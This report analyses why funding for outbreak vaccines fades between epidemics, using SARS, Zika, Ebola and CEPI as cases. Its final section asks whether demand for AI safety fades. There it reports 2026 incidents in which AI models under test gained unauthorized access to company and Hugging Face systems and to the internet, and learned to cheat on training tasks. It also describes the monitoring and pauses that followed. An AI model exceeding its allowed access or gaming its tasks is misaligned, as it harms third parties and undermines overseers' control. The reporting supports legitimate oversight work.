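In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the political economist Anthony Downs described a similar pattern, which he called the issue-attention cycle. A problem gets little public notice until a dramatic event causes alarm and confidence that it can be solved. People then discover how much a solution would cost, lose interest, and move on to another problem. Downs based this on observing American politics and did not measure it. He also noted that agencies and programs created while interest is high often outlast it, so a country can end the cycle better prepared than it began.

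In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested part of the political explanation by comparing county votes in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief payments after a disaster, but not for money spent preparing for one. They estimated that a dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of future damage. If voters respond to vaccines in the same way, a politician gains more from emergency funding during an outbreak than from a smaller yearly budget after it. This is only an analogy, because disaster relief goes directly to people in a particular county and vaccine research does not.

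People lose interest in protection even when the money and the risk are their own. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), Justin Gallagher studied flood insurance across the United States. The number of policies in a flooded community rose by about 9 percent the year after the flood, then fell back to its earlier level over roughly nine years. The increase was about a third as large in unflooded communities that shared a television market with flooded ones. The pattern fits a model in which people forget past floods or never learn about them.

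Flood insurance isolates the effect of attention better than vaccine funding does. A flood usually leaves the chance of another flood about the same, so a household that drops its policy a few years later is no safer than when it bought the policy. But a Zika epidemic leaves many people immune, which lowers the risk for a while. Part of the fall in Zika funding was a sensible response to that change, though we can't tell from the funding data how large that part was.

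### A simple model of fading funds

A simple calculation shows why a large initial budget may not be enough to finish a vaccine. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that funding starts at a rate of $100 million a year and declines smoothly, halving every year. The most a program can ever receive is:

total funding = starting rate × half-life ÷ ln 2

If funding starts at $100 million a year and declines continuously, halving every year, the total is $100 million divided by ln 2 (about 0.693), or about $144 million. A program that costs $500 million would therefore never finish. If the budget instead stayed level during each year and halved at the end of it, the total would be $200 million, which is still far too little.

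| Half-life of funding | Total ever received | Yearly rate after seven years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $144 million | $0.8 million |
| 2 years | $289 million | $9 million |
| 3.5 years | $505 million | $25 million |
| 5 years | $721 million | $38 million |

The program's funding needs a half-life of about 3.5 years to total $500 million, and the last of that money would take decades to arrive. For the full amount to arrive within ten years, the half-life has to be about 4.3 years.

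A one-year half-life is close to what happened with Zika, where worldwide vaccine funding halved about every 12 and a half months between 2017 and 2019. The decline then slowed. Funding was $23 million in 2023, but it would have been below $3 million if it had kept halving every year. A better model would therefore include a small amount of funding that continues every year. Even with an extra $20 million a year, the $500 million program would still take about 18 years to finish.

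The problem is worse because funding is highest at the start, when a vaccine needs only laboratory work and small trials. Young and colleagues estimate that Phase 3 costs about $200 million, and it begins at least seven years into a normal program. Even if funding took 3.5 years to halve, only about $126 million would still be to come at that point. To finish the program, the sponsor would need to have saved some of the early money, but a public agency usually cannot keep a yearly budget for a trial that may happen seven years later.

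The program could fit its funding if the funding declined more slowly, the vaccine cost less, or a funder set aside the full amount at the start. A lower cost may be possible. Gouglas and colleagues estimated that getting one Zika vaccine through phase 2a would cost $149 million to $158 million, only slightly more than the model's $144 million. If regulators accepted antibody levels or a human challenge trial in place of phase 3, even funding that declined quickly might pay for most of the work.

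### The case for stopping

Funders had good reasons to stop funding these programs. SARS has not returned, and the isolation and hospital hygiene that ended the outbreak could probably end another. A finished SARS vaccine would have spent two decades in storage, and expired doses would have needed replacing.

A finished vaccine might also have been a poor one. The candidates that were ready first, such as Sinovac's SARS vaccine and Moderna's first Zika candidate, were not the best ones. A funder that waited could buy newer technology later. Getting even one SARS candidate through phase 2a would have meant paying for many that failed, and there would still have been no outbreak in which to test whether the one that succeeded protected people.

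Other diseases were killing people in the meantime. Head and colleagues compared research funding with disease burden, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), the years of healthy life lost to illness or early death. From 2000 to 2017, pneumonia research received $33 for each DALY the disease caused in 2017, tuberculosis $156 and HIV $772. Moving money from SARS research to pneumonia research would have directed it at a disease that was certain to return every year.

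General research may also have been a better way to prepare than a vaccine against one virus. Kiszewski and colleagues found that the NIH spent $17.2 billion from 2000 to 2019 on the vaccine technologies that developers later used against COVID-19. Someone deciding in 2008 could reasonably have preferred to improve those technologies and wait to see which virus came next.

These arguments are strong reasons not to pay for phase 3 trials and a factory, but they are a weaker defense of what funders did. The money taken from SARS did not reliably go where it could do the most good. Head and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.30) between research funding and disease burden, and little sign that pandemic risk guided the choices. Much of the new money went to the most recent outbreak.

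Funding also fell while evidence of the danger grew. In 2013 a team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology reported that a SARS-like virus from bats could infect human cells. Baric's group then attached the spike of another bat virus to a SARS-like virus adapted to mice, and the combined virus also infected human cells. From 2016, a bat coronavirus killed about 25,000 piglets in Guangdong. But in September 2019 the US government ended Predict, a program that looked for such viruses in animals.

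Those warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Undark interviewed coronavirus specialists in 2020, when events had just proved them right, but specialists in other viruses had also warned that theirs might cause the next pandemic. A funder could not have afforded a full response to every warning, but it could have funded something cheaper for several of them.

### What is it worth to keep a candidate ready?

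A funder does not have to choose between finishing a vaccine and abandoning it. It can keep the candidate at a restart point and decide later, when it knows whether the disease has returned. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later option value. Keeping a candidate ready is worthwhile if the expected benefit each year exceeds the yearly cost:

expected benefit = chance of an outbreak × loss it would cause × share of the loss a working vaccine would prevent × chance the candidate works

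No public cost figure exists for the programs described here, so suppose it costs $3 million a year to store a SARS vaccine, test it regularly and employ a few people who know how to make it. The loss of $12.5 trillion in the table is an estimate for COVID-19 cited by Mbanya and colleagues. They also cite a study estimating that a pandemic of that size occurs every 129 years on average. In the table, one in ten of these pandemics is assumed to involve a virus related to SARS. The other inputs are illustrative.

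| Outbreak | Chance per year | Loss | Share prevented | Chance candidate works | Expected benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS returns on the scale of 2003 | 1% | $40 billion | 5% | 20% | $4 million |
| The same, but less likely | 0.2% | $40 billion | 5% | 20% | $0.8 million |
| A related virus causes a pandemic like COVID-19 | 0.08% | $12.5 trillion | 1% | 20% | $20 million |
| The same, but the old vaccine hardly helps | 0.08% | $12.5 trillion | 0.1% | 20% | $2 million |

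The $3 million is justified in two of the four scenarios. If funders expected only the original SARS virus to return, the decision depends on whether the chance of that is closer to one in 100 each year or one in 500. The 22 years without a case don't settle which is right, since even a 13 percent annual chance would leave about a one in 20 chance of a gap that long. Narrowing the range requires knowledge of the virus and its animal hosts.

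The largest benefit would come if a related virus caused a worse outbreak, and its size depends almost entirely on how much the old candidate would help. COVID-19 suggests that a SARS vaccine would have given little direct protection but might have saved a few months in developing a new one. In a pandemic that costs trillions of dollars, saving a few months could easily be worth more than 1 percent of the loss. But a developer using newer technology might be faster anyway, in which case the old candidate would save no time.

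The calculation supports keeping only one or two good candidates, because a second is useful mainly if the first fails but costs just as much to maintain. It may also be worth paying for early trials as well as storage. By the earlier estimates, phases 1 and 2 for a single candidate cost about $15 million to $42 million. At 5 percent interest, spending that once is equivalent to paying $0.8 million to $2.1 million a year, which is less than the assumed cost of storage. On these numbers, paying for Baylor's phase 1 trial in 2016 would have been a reasonable bet, even without knowing that COVID-19 was coming.

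The argument is stronger for Zika, because the virus still circulates and new outbreaks are likely. Immunity across a population also declines as children are born who have never had the disease, so the chance of another epidemic tends to rise in the same years that funding falls. The gap between emergencies can be short. Mbanya and colleagues report that mpox research funding fell by nearly two-thirds in 2023, the year WHO ended the first mpox emergency. WHO declared a second one in 2024.

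Companies were probably right to stop, given what they stood to gain. They earn money from sales, but most of the benefit in the table would go to people who never buy the vaccine. Governments have less of an excuse. They were right not to pay for phase 3 trials that could not show whether a vaccine worked, but letting nearly every SARS team break up to save a few million dollars a year was probably a mistake.

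### The mRNA cancellations of 2025

Funding can also disappear because politicians oppose a technology. On August 5, 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that BARDA would wind down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the department would spend the money on other kinds of vaccine. The department let a few late-stage contracts finish.

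The scientific case for abandoning mRNA vaccines was weak. CIDRAP's *RNA vaccine funding cuts threaten decades of scientific progress* discusses the cuts in the context of rising antivaccine sentiment and cites an estimate that COVID-19 vaccination saved 18 million lives in its first year. mRNA vaccines protect less well against infection than against severe illness, but that is a reason to improve them.

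Interest was already fading before this decision. Mbanya and colleagues report that funding for vaccines against priority diseases, including COVID-19, fell by 42 percent in 2023, when NIH cut its spending by $654 million and BARDA by $650 million. Fleming, who mapped grants for coronavirus vaccines from 2020 through 2025, found an early surge followed by a steep decline, especially in the United States. Totals through 2025 reflect both fading interest and politics, so neither explains the whole decline.

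Bird flu helps to distinguish demand decay from a decision against a particular technology. In May 2025 the US health department cancelled a contract with Moderna for an mRNA vaccine against H5N1 bird flu, which was then infecting American poultry and dairy cattle. In demand decay, funders withdraw because a threat seems to have passed, and they tend to withdraw from every type of vaccine. Here the threat was growing, and the government singled out mRNA while continuing to fund other vaccine technologies. CEPI, the international vaccine fund, later agreed to support a late-stage trial of Moderna's vaccine, so its development continued despite the American cancellation.

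Setting aside $500 million at the start would protect a program from fading interest, but a hostile government could still cancel a signed contract. Protecting against cancellation requires several funders and more than one type of vaccine, and most outbreak diseases had neither. From 2014 to 2023, US agencies supplied 80 percent of all government funding for vaccines against priority diseases other than COVID-19.

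## What has kept other outbreak vaccines alive between outbreaks?

Ebola vaccines face much the same problem as SARS and Zika vaccines, because outbreaks are rare and most end within months. Several related viruses cause Ebola, including the Zaire, Sudan and Bundibugyo viruses, and a vaccine against one may not protect against the others. Regulators have approved vaccines only against the Zaire virus. The main one is Merck's Ervebo, which was nearly lost before a sponsor able to finish developing it took it on.

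### Ervebo's years without a sponsor

Canadian government scientists developed the Ebola vaccine Ervebo in the early 2000s. They altered vesicular stomatitis virus, which mainly infects livestock, to carry Ebola's surface protein, a method called rVSV. A single injection protected monkeys, but the American virologist Thomas Geisbert, who worked on the vaccine with US Army money, found little commercial interest. "It's not a moneymaker," he says in *The Most Promising Ebola Vaccine Has Been Sitting on the Shelf* (2026).

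The Canadian laboratory made doses fit for human use but still had not tested them in people as of April 2014, according to *Against all odds*, a history by the nonprofit vaccine developer IAVI. Canada had spent at least $5.3 million on the vaccine before licensing it in 2010 to NewLink Genetics, a small Iowa company, for $205,000. PBS's *Behind the life-saving Ebola vaccine is a story of missed opportunity* reports that no large company wanted it. *Chasing an Ebola vaccine*, in Maclean's, found that the vaccine made little progress under NewLink until Ebola reached West Africa.

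The Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016 infected about 29,000 people, according to *Current state of Ebola virus vaccines* (Woolsey and Geisbert, 2021). The US Department of Defense gave NewLink a $1 million contract in August 2014, and human trials began in October. In November, Merck took over the vaccine for $30 million up front, about 150 times what NewLink had paid for it four years earlier.

### The trial in Guinea

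Ebola cases were already falling when the main efficacy trial opened in Guinea in the spring of 2015. Researchers used ring vaccination, a strategy from the campaign that eradicated smallpox. When a laboratory confirms a case, a team lists the patient's contacts and those people's contacts, and offers the vaccine to everyone in this ring.

The researchers randomly assigned each ring to be vaccinated immediately or 21 days later, then compared how many people fell ill. They counted only cases that began at least ten days after the ring's assignment, since anyone who fell ill sooner had probably caught the virus before the vaccine could work. Ana Maria Henao-Restrepo and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2017.

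| | Immediate vaccination | Vaccination after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rings | 51 | 47 |
| Eligible people | 3,232 | 3,096 |
| People vaccinated on schedule | 2,119 | 2,041 |
| Cases from day 10 onward | 0 among the vaccinated, 7 among others eligible | 16 among all eligible |

Comparing the zero cases with the 16 gives an efficacy of 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 69 to 100 percent. This somewhat favors the vaccine, because it compares people who accepted vaccination with everyone eligible, including people who refused. Comparing everyone eligible in both groups gives seven cases against 16, a difference that could be due to chance. But that comparison understates the vaccine's effect, since a third of the eligible people in the immediate rings did not receive it on schedule. The vaccine very probably worked well, though the trial could not show how close its efficacy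 was to 100 percent.

Two other trials of the same vaccine in the same epidemic could not measure efficacy. In Liberia, researchers had planned for about 28,000 participants but stopped at 1,500 because cases had become rare. In Sierra Leone, researchers enrolled more than 8,000 health workers and recorded no Ebola cases among them.

The ring design did better because it recruited people around known cases. About 0.5 percent of the eligible people in the delayed rings fell ill within roughly three weeks, four times the share of Sanofi's Zika participants who had confirmed cases in a year. The method suits diseases that pass directly between people and make most patients visibly ill. It would be much harder to use for Zika, because mosquitoes carry the virus and many infected people have no symptoms to alert a vaccination team.

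### From the trial to approval

Merck now had evidence that its vaccine worked, but the epidemic was ending and Merck still had to finish the manufacturing work. In January 2016 Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for lower-income countries, paid Merck $5 million in advance toward future purchases. In return, Merck agreed to keep 300,000 doses available for emergencies and to apply for approval. The US government also paid for part of the development.

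Brown (2018) wrote in May 2018 that the Ebola vaccine, then about 15 years old, was still not ready for widespread use. That August, a new outbreak of Zaire ebolavirus began in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It became the second largest Ebola outbreak on record, with about 3,470 cases, and health workers vaccinated more than 300,000 people. Because of Gavi's agreement, they did not have to wait for Merck to start making the vaccine.

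The European Commission approved Ervebo in November 2019 and the FDA followed in December. The FDA still based its judgment of efficacy on the Guinea trial. Its approval also earned Merck a priority review voucher, which entitles a company to a faster FDA review of another drug. Companies can sell these vouchers, which then went for about $100 million each. Ervebo therefore had two kinds of pull funding, but both came after public money and a huge epidemic had removed most of the scientific risk.

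### Uganda's two Sudan-virus outbreaks

Ervebo does not protect against the Sudan virus. When Uganda declared a Sudan virus outbreak in September 2022, several candidate vaccines existed, but none was ready to use there. WHO and Uganda planned a ring trial, but the first doses arrived 79 days after the declaration. The last known patient had left hospital eight days earlier, so there were no new patients to form rings around.

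| | 2022–2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak declared | September 20, 2022 | January 30, 2025 |
| First trial doses in Uganda | December 8, 2022 | Already stored there |
| First vaccination in an efficacy trial | None | February 3, 2025 |
| Confirmed cases | 142 | 12 |
| Outbreak declared over | January 11, 2023 | April 26, 2025 |

The failed effort left vaccine doses in Uganda, where researchers had a trial protocol ready. In 2022 Merck had filled vials from its existing stock of bulk Sudan vaccine and donated them to IAVI, according to IAVI (2026). The following year IAVI began a phase 1 trial in American adults, who tolerated the vaccine and had immune responses at all three dose levels tested.

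When the virus returned, the trial in Kampala started four days after the outbreak was announced. ABC News' *Uganda begins Ebola vaccine trial after new outbreak kills a nurse* reported that health authorities had more than 2,000 doses. Mark Feinberg, who runs IAVI, credited the stored doses with allowing the trial to start "in just days" (IAVI (2025)).

The 2025 trial did not have enough cases to measure efficacy. In the earlier sample-size example, even a vaccine that prevents 80 percent of cases needs 13 cases in the trial. Uganda had only 12 confirmed cases in the whole outbreak, and the ones that prompted researchers to form a ring could not count toward the 13. *The Most Promising Ebola Vaccine Has Been Sitting on the Shelf* mentions the vaccine's success in this trial, but the success was that the trial started quickly. Preparation removed a delay of at least 11 weeks but did not solve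 the shortage of cases.

### How CEPI works

CEPI, the international vaccine fund, grew out of the West African epidemic. Its founders wanted to avoid another case like Ervebo, in which a promising vaccine waited years for someone to pay for human trials. CEPI chooses a few diseases that could cause epidemics, starting with Lassa fever, Nipah and MERS, and funds several candidates for each because most will fail. CEPI aims to take candidates through phase 2a before an outbreak, then keep a reserve of doses so that an efficacy trial can start when cases appear.

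CEPI also negotiates access before anyone knows whether the vaccine works. Developers agree to supply affected countries at affordable prices, and many contracts let CEPI move a project to another manufacturer if the developer drops it. Terms like these would have addressed the price dispute over Sanofi's Zika vaccine and made it easier for someone else to continue the work when Sanofi left. They also put some companies off, and CEPI loosened its first access policy after companies objected. Doctors Without Borders criticized the weaker version.

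CEPI's record is mixed. It helped fund Ixchiq, the chikungunya vaccine that the FDA approved in 2023 and suspended in 2025. In June 2026, a European Medicines Agency committee recommended limiting Ixchiq to people at high risk of infection, after reports of meningitis in vaccinated people, including healthy young adults (Cannon (2026), in *Industry Insights*). CEPI also funded IAVI's Lassa vaccine, which has reached phase 2 in West Africa. The University of Oxford's Nipah vaccine entered phase 2 in Bangladesh in late 2025, and CEPI is paying for a reserve of up to 100,000 doses. No regulator has approved a vaccine for any of CEPI's first three diseases.

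CEPI also drops candidates. In 2022, CEPI and Inovio ended work on Inovio's DNA vaccines for MERS and Lassa. Stopping weak candidates is part of the plan, since they use money that could fund better ones. Some of the work can also be useful for other diseases. CEPI had been funding Oxford's MERS vaccine since 2018, and in 2020 the Oxford team used the same technology, ChAdOx1, for the COVID-19 vaccine it made with AstraZeneca.

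CEPI cannot count on permanent funding. It asked donors for $3.5 billion for 2022 through 2026 and received pledges of about $1.5 billion at its main fundraising conference. Those pledges were about half the minimum that Gouglas and colleagues had estimated for their 11 diseases. CEPI's five-year plan ends in 2026, so it needs new pledges for later years.

### The Bundibugyo outbreak of 2026

CEPI was set up to deal with threats like the Bundibugyo virus, but it had barely started work on this one. Scientists identified the virus during an outbreak in Uganda in 2007, and it caused a second outbreak in Congo in 2012. A third began in eastern Congo in May 2026. By November 17 it had caused 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths there, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

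A promising vaccine had existed for 15 years, but nobody had tested it in humans. In 2011 Geisbert used the method behind Ervebo to make a Bundibugyo version and gave it to three macaques. None showed symptoms after he infected them, while two-thirds of the unvaccinated animals died. In a 2023 study, most monkeys survived even when researchers vaccinated them 20 to 30 minutes after infection. Protection after infection matters for ring vaccination because some people in a ring have already caught the virus, though a real team could never arrive so quickly.

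Oxford and Moderna had technologies they could adapt but little or no animal data for Bundibugyo. In January 2026, four months before the outbreak, CEPI and the European Union offered Oxford, Moderna and Leipzig University up to $27 million for vaccines that would each cover several Ebola-like viruses, including Bundibugyo (Dalberg's *The next Ebola outbreak is predictable*).

Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* (2026) attributes the missing vaccine to the lack of a predictable market. That explains why companies stayed away, but scientists and public funders also forecast wrongly which virus would return. Geisbert had considered Bundibugyo the least likely of the dangerous Ebola viruses to come back. Leonie Mayer, a German vaccine researcher, told DW's *Ebola* that many of her colleagues expected Sudan virus instead. This was a reasonable guess, since Bundibugyo had caused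 only two recorded outbreaks, both small. The Sudan vaccine was further along because of this forecast, and it proved useful in 2025.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| May 17 | WHO declares an international emergency | |
| June 1 | CEPI announces money for three candidates | Hundreds |
| July 13 | Oxford announces its phase 1 trial in Britain | 2,124 by July 17 |
| October 23 | Efficacy trial opens in Congo with Ervebo | 9,552 by October 21 |
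| November 30 | Oxford's vaccine joins the trial | Over 12,100 |

WHO's experts ranked Geisbert's vaccine first, but it soon fell behind Oxford's candidate in manufacturing. IAVI took over Geisbert's vaccine and first had to prepare the virus for manufacturing. WXXI News' *What will it take to get a vaccine for the Ebola strain* (2026) reported in June that making enough doses for larger trials could take seven to nine months. By August, the Serum Institute of India, one of the world's largest vaccine makers, had produced about 620,000 doses of Oxford's candidate, though nobody yet knew whether it worked.

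Even with those doses in storage, the Oxford vaccine took another three months to enter an efficacy trial. Researchers first needed phase 1 data on safety and antibodies, a WHO advisory group had to review the data, and Congo's regulator had to approve the vaccine's use in the trial. If someone had completed phase 1 for a Bundibugyo vaccine before the outbreak, most of that work would already have been done.

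A finished vaccine might not have reached a trial quickly either. Ervebo was approved, in stock and familiar to Congolese health workers, yet its trial against Bundibugyo opened more than five months after the emergency declaration. The case for trying it was uncertain until researchers found that recipients' antibodies could stop Bundibugyo from entering cells (Technology Networks' *Existing Vaccine May Help Counter Ebola Outbreak* (2026)). Conflict in the region also made any trial difficult, and NIAID, which had helped run Ebola vaccine trials in 2014, had since lost the division that did that work. The Kampala trial, which started in four days with a university research institute nearby, is probably the best case.

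### What the Congo trial can measure

The Congolese trial, Tumaini, can test several vaccines under one protocol. Its teams vaccinate contacts of confirmed patients. For Ervebo, people can join 1 to 21 days after exposure, and the researchers mainly want to know whether the vaccine reduces severe illness and death (Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo*). Moderna's vaccine was due to join the trial next, and doses were in Congo by the end of November.

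Tumaini's researchers have plenty of cases, unlike the Zika researchers. UN agencies and their partners reported 400 to 500 new cases a week in mid-November (allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026)). The difficulty is finding people in time. Of the 720 deaths that WHO counted over three weeks, 452 happened outside treatment centers, which suggests that health workers often learn of a case too late to protect the person's contacts. Violence makes it even harder to find people in time.

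Cases could also shift away from the trial sites. The first Oxford doses went to people in Bunia, where new cases had already halved. Tumaini's single protocol should make it easier to add sites elsewhere, but only in places teams can reach safely.

In early December the trial had no efficacy result, and WHO did not expect one for several months. Buyers were further ahead than they had been with Ervebo at the same stage. Gavi had committed up to $40 million to help manufacturers prepare and had signed an agreement for up to 1.5 million doses of the Oxford vaccine, according to allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026). Doctors Without Borders still worried about affordability and wanted a price based on manufacturing cost plus a reasonable profit (WFTV, *A new vaccine being tested in Congo aims to halt the spread*, 2026).

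### Which tool solves which problem?

The programs that made progress between outbreaks used six main tools. Each addresses a different reason vaccines stall, so none can replace all the others.

| Tool | Problem it addresses | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year funding | Money leaves when cases fall | CEPI's Lassa program | Funders must renew it and choose the right diseases |
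| Purchase commitment | No predictable customers | Gavi and Ervebo, 2016 | Too distant a reward for an early candidate |
| Dose reserve | The outbreak ends before doses arrive | Sudan vaccine in Uganda, 2025 | Doses expire and may not match the next virus |
| Pre-approved protocol | Reviews and planning use up the outbreak | Uganda, 2025 | It cannot supply cases |
| Restart point | Staff, records and materials disperse | BARDA's plan for Sanofi's Zika vaccine | Someone must still pay for the restart |
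| Product with an everyday market | Factories and skilled staff sit idle | Valneva's IXIARO | It preserves the process but does not finish the candidate |

Multi-year funding addresses demand decay most directly. It would have helped Baylor's SARS vaccine and Geisbert's Bundibugyo vaccine more than the other measures here, because both had good animal results but no money for phase 1. But it can't cover every virus, so funders have to guess which one will come next. CEPI has recently backed vaccines that each cover several related viruses, which is one way to limit the harm from a wrong guess. Such vaccines are harder to design, and none was ready in time for this outbreak.

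Purchase commitments work best late in development. Gavi needed only $5 million in 2016 because Merck already had strong evidence for its vaccine. The same offer to Baylor would have done little, because Baylor or a company would have had to pay for years of trials before receiving any money. Valneva's Zika vaccine is closer to the point where a purchase commitment could help, but the buyer would have to say what evidence it would accept in place of an efficacy trial.

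A useful dose reserve can be small for a disease that suits ring vaccination. Teams in Guinea vaccinated about 42 people in each ring assigned to immediate vaccination. At that rate, the 2,000 doses in Uganda could have supplied nearly 50 rings, about as many as Guinea's whole immediate-vaccination group. A Zika trial at the infection rate Sanofi found would have needed thousands more doses, and researchers would have had to guess which countries to store them in.

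A protocol costs little compared with a dose reserve, and the two work best together. In 2022 Uganda had a trial planned but no vaccine, while in 2026 Congo had hundreds of thousands of Oxford doses available before any efficacy trial had begun. Regulators can agree in advance on who may join a trial, how researchers will count cases and what results would justify wider use. They may still want to review new safety data before allowing an untested vaccine, so a protocol saves the most time when phase 1 is already complete.

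Geisbert's vaccine was left on the shelf with published animal data but no manufacturer and no starting material suitable for making human doses. CEPI offered IAVI up to $3.2 million to begin the manufacturing work. Someone could have paid for that work at any time after 2013, and it would probably have saved months in 2026. At the $3 million a year assumed earlier for keeping a SARS candidate ready, maintaining this one for 13 years would have cost about $39 million. CEPI committed about $62 million to Bundibugyo vaccines in a single week of June. Maintaining the vaccine was clearly the cheaper choice in hindsight, but keeping ten such candidates ready would have cost a funder $390 million, with no guarantee that a Bundibugyo vaccine was among them.

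Making everyday products avoids some of this guessing, because it keeps factories and staff busy whichever virus comes next. The Serum Institute sells routine childhood vaccines, and it had made AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine with ChAdOx1, the technology Oxford later used for its Bundibugyo candidate. This let that candidate, which had hardly any animal data, reach an efficacy trial before the one WHO had ranked first. The advantage depends on continued sales. AstraZeneca withdrew its COVID-19 vaccine in 2024 for lack of demand, so manufacturers that want to keep using ChAdOx1 now need another reason to maintain the skill.

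## Does demand for AI safety measures fade after a contained incident?

Money was the easiest part of vaccine demand to track, because researchers count grants and contracts every year. AI companies don't publish comparable figures for safety work, so anyone judging whether demand for AI safety measures is fading has to look at money, computing power, staff time, pauses in training, the alignment techniques that companies adopt, binding rules, and public attention.

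Responses to a contained AI incident fade at different rates. A training pause is supposed to end, usually within weeks, and engineers lent to a safety project eventually return to their old teams. A monitoring system may run for years once it is part of the training process, though it costs money every day. A law stays in force until legislators repeal it or courts strike it down. Public attention can disappear within days and return just as quickly. The end of a pause is therefore weak evidence that demand for safety measures has faded. It would be more worrying if a company restarted training without fixing anything, or later removed the safeguards it had added.

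### The Hugging Face breach and the response

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally gained unauthorized access to parts of the company's research systems and to those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models obtained limited private data from Hugging Face but did not affect OpenAI customers' data, so the incident was contained.

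Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped check OpenAI's findings. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behavior independently.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| July 30 | Anthropic reports three incidents involving its own models |
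| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the two nonprofits publish their findings |
| August 31 | Anthropic reports that most of its paused work has resumed |
| September 12 | Anthropic's chief executive calls for the industry to slow down |
| About September 20 | OpenAI stops training its most capable models after another incident |
| September 29 | Six companies sign a voluntary White House accord |
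| October 1 | OpenAI resumes training |
| October 15 | Anthropic announces that METR staff have employee-like access |
| December 3 | The White House announces target dates for the accord |

OpenAI's first pause covered reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26. The work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research," according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

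OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to investigate its own tests. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another on August 4. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, internal ones briefly, and higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. By August 31 the evaluations and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk training was still awaiting review. Many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders had signed a letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI development.

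It is hard to say how much of this the breach caused. OpenAI told reporters that its measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had also decided on August 7 that Astra, an upcoming model, might have critical cyber capabilities, which gave it a second reason to tighten security.

Anthropic's largest staff move began in April and was unrelated to the breach, although Fortune (2026) described it alongside the companies' responses that summer. The company transferred about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, paused most new product features, and moved some researchers to security and safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer, before the July incidents.

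In the same month, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems and put them back only after fixing them. The company did this because it was worried about its models' growing abilities and had seen them learn to cheat on tasks, not because a public incident had forced it to. Some demand for safety measures evidently exists without an alarming event, so a company's safety effort may not fall to zero once concern about an incident fades.

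### What lasted until December?

By early December, more of the response had lasted or grown than had lapsed. The pauses had mostly ended, as expected. In its second pause, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access in September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had AI agents test its defenses, fixed the weaknesses they found, and barred internet access before restarting.

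The second pause was shorter than the first, but OpenAI did not necessarily take the problem less seriously. The second pause covered internal use of the company's frontier models as well as reinforcement learning, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI may also have restarted sooner because it had already done much of the security work over the summer.

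On October 22, METR and Redwood published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, which had found more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI's new monitoring rules will be a better test of lasting demand than its pauses. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The company estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the cost of running the monitored models, an expense that continues even when nothing goes wrong. Monitoring is one of the first places where demand might fade, since the company could save money by doing less of it and outsiders might not notice for some time.

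New training methods and tests are probably more durable, because developers repeat them when preparing each model. OpenAI extended its alignment training to more stages of development and made greater use of rewards for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. After its own incidents, Anthropic added tests for the behavior involved. In a later assessment, it admitted that its earlier tests had not revealed the risk of misalignment this severe, and that finding the most worrying behavior before release remained difficult. Tests can also become outdated as models change.

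Outside scrutiny increased. Anthropic promised stronger independent assessment in September, and a month later its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. It was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Six METR employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. But the arrangement is voluntary and depends on Anthropic continuing to provide access.

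AI development did not slow in the same way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on September 12 for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. On November 5, METR released a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the study found the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

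That finding is hard for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of the conclusions matched his own and defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping others go faster.

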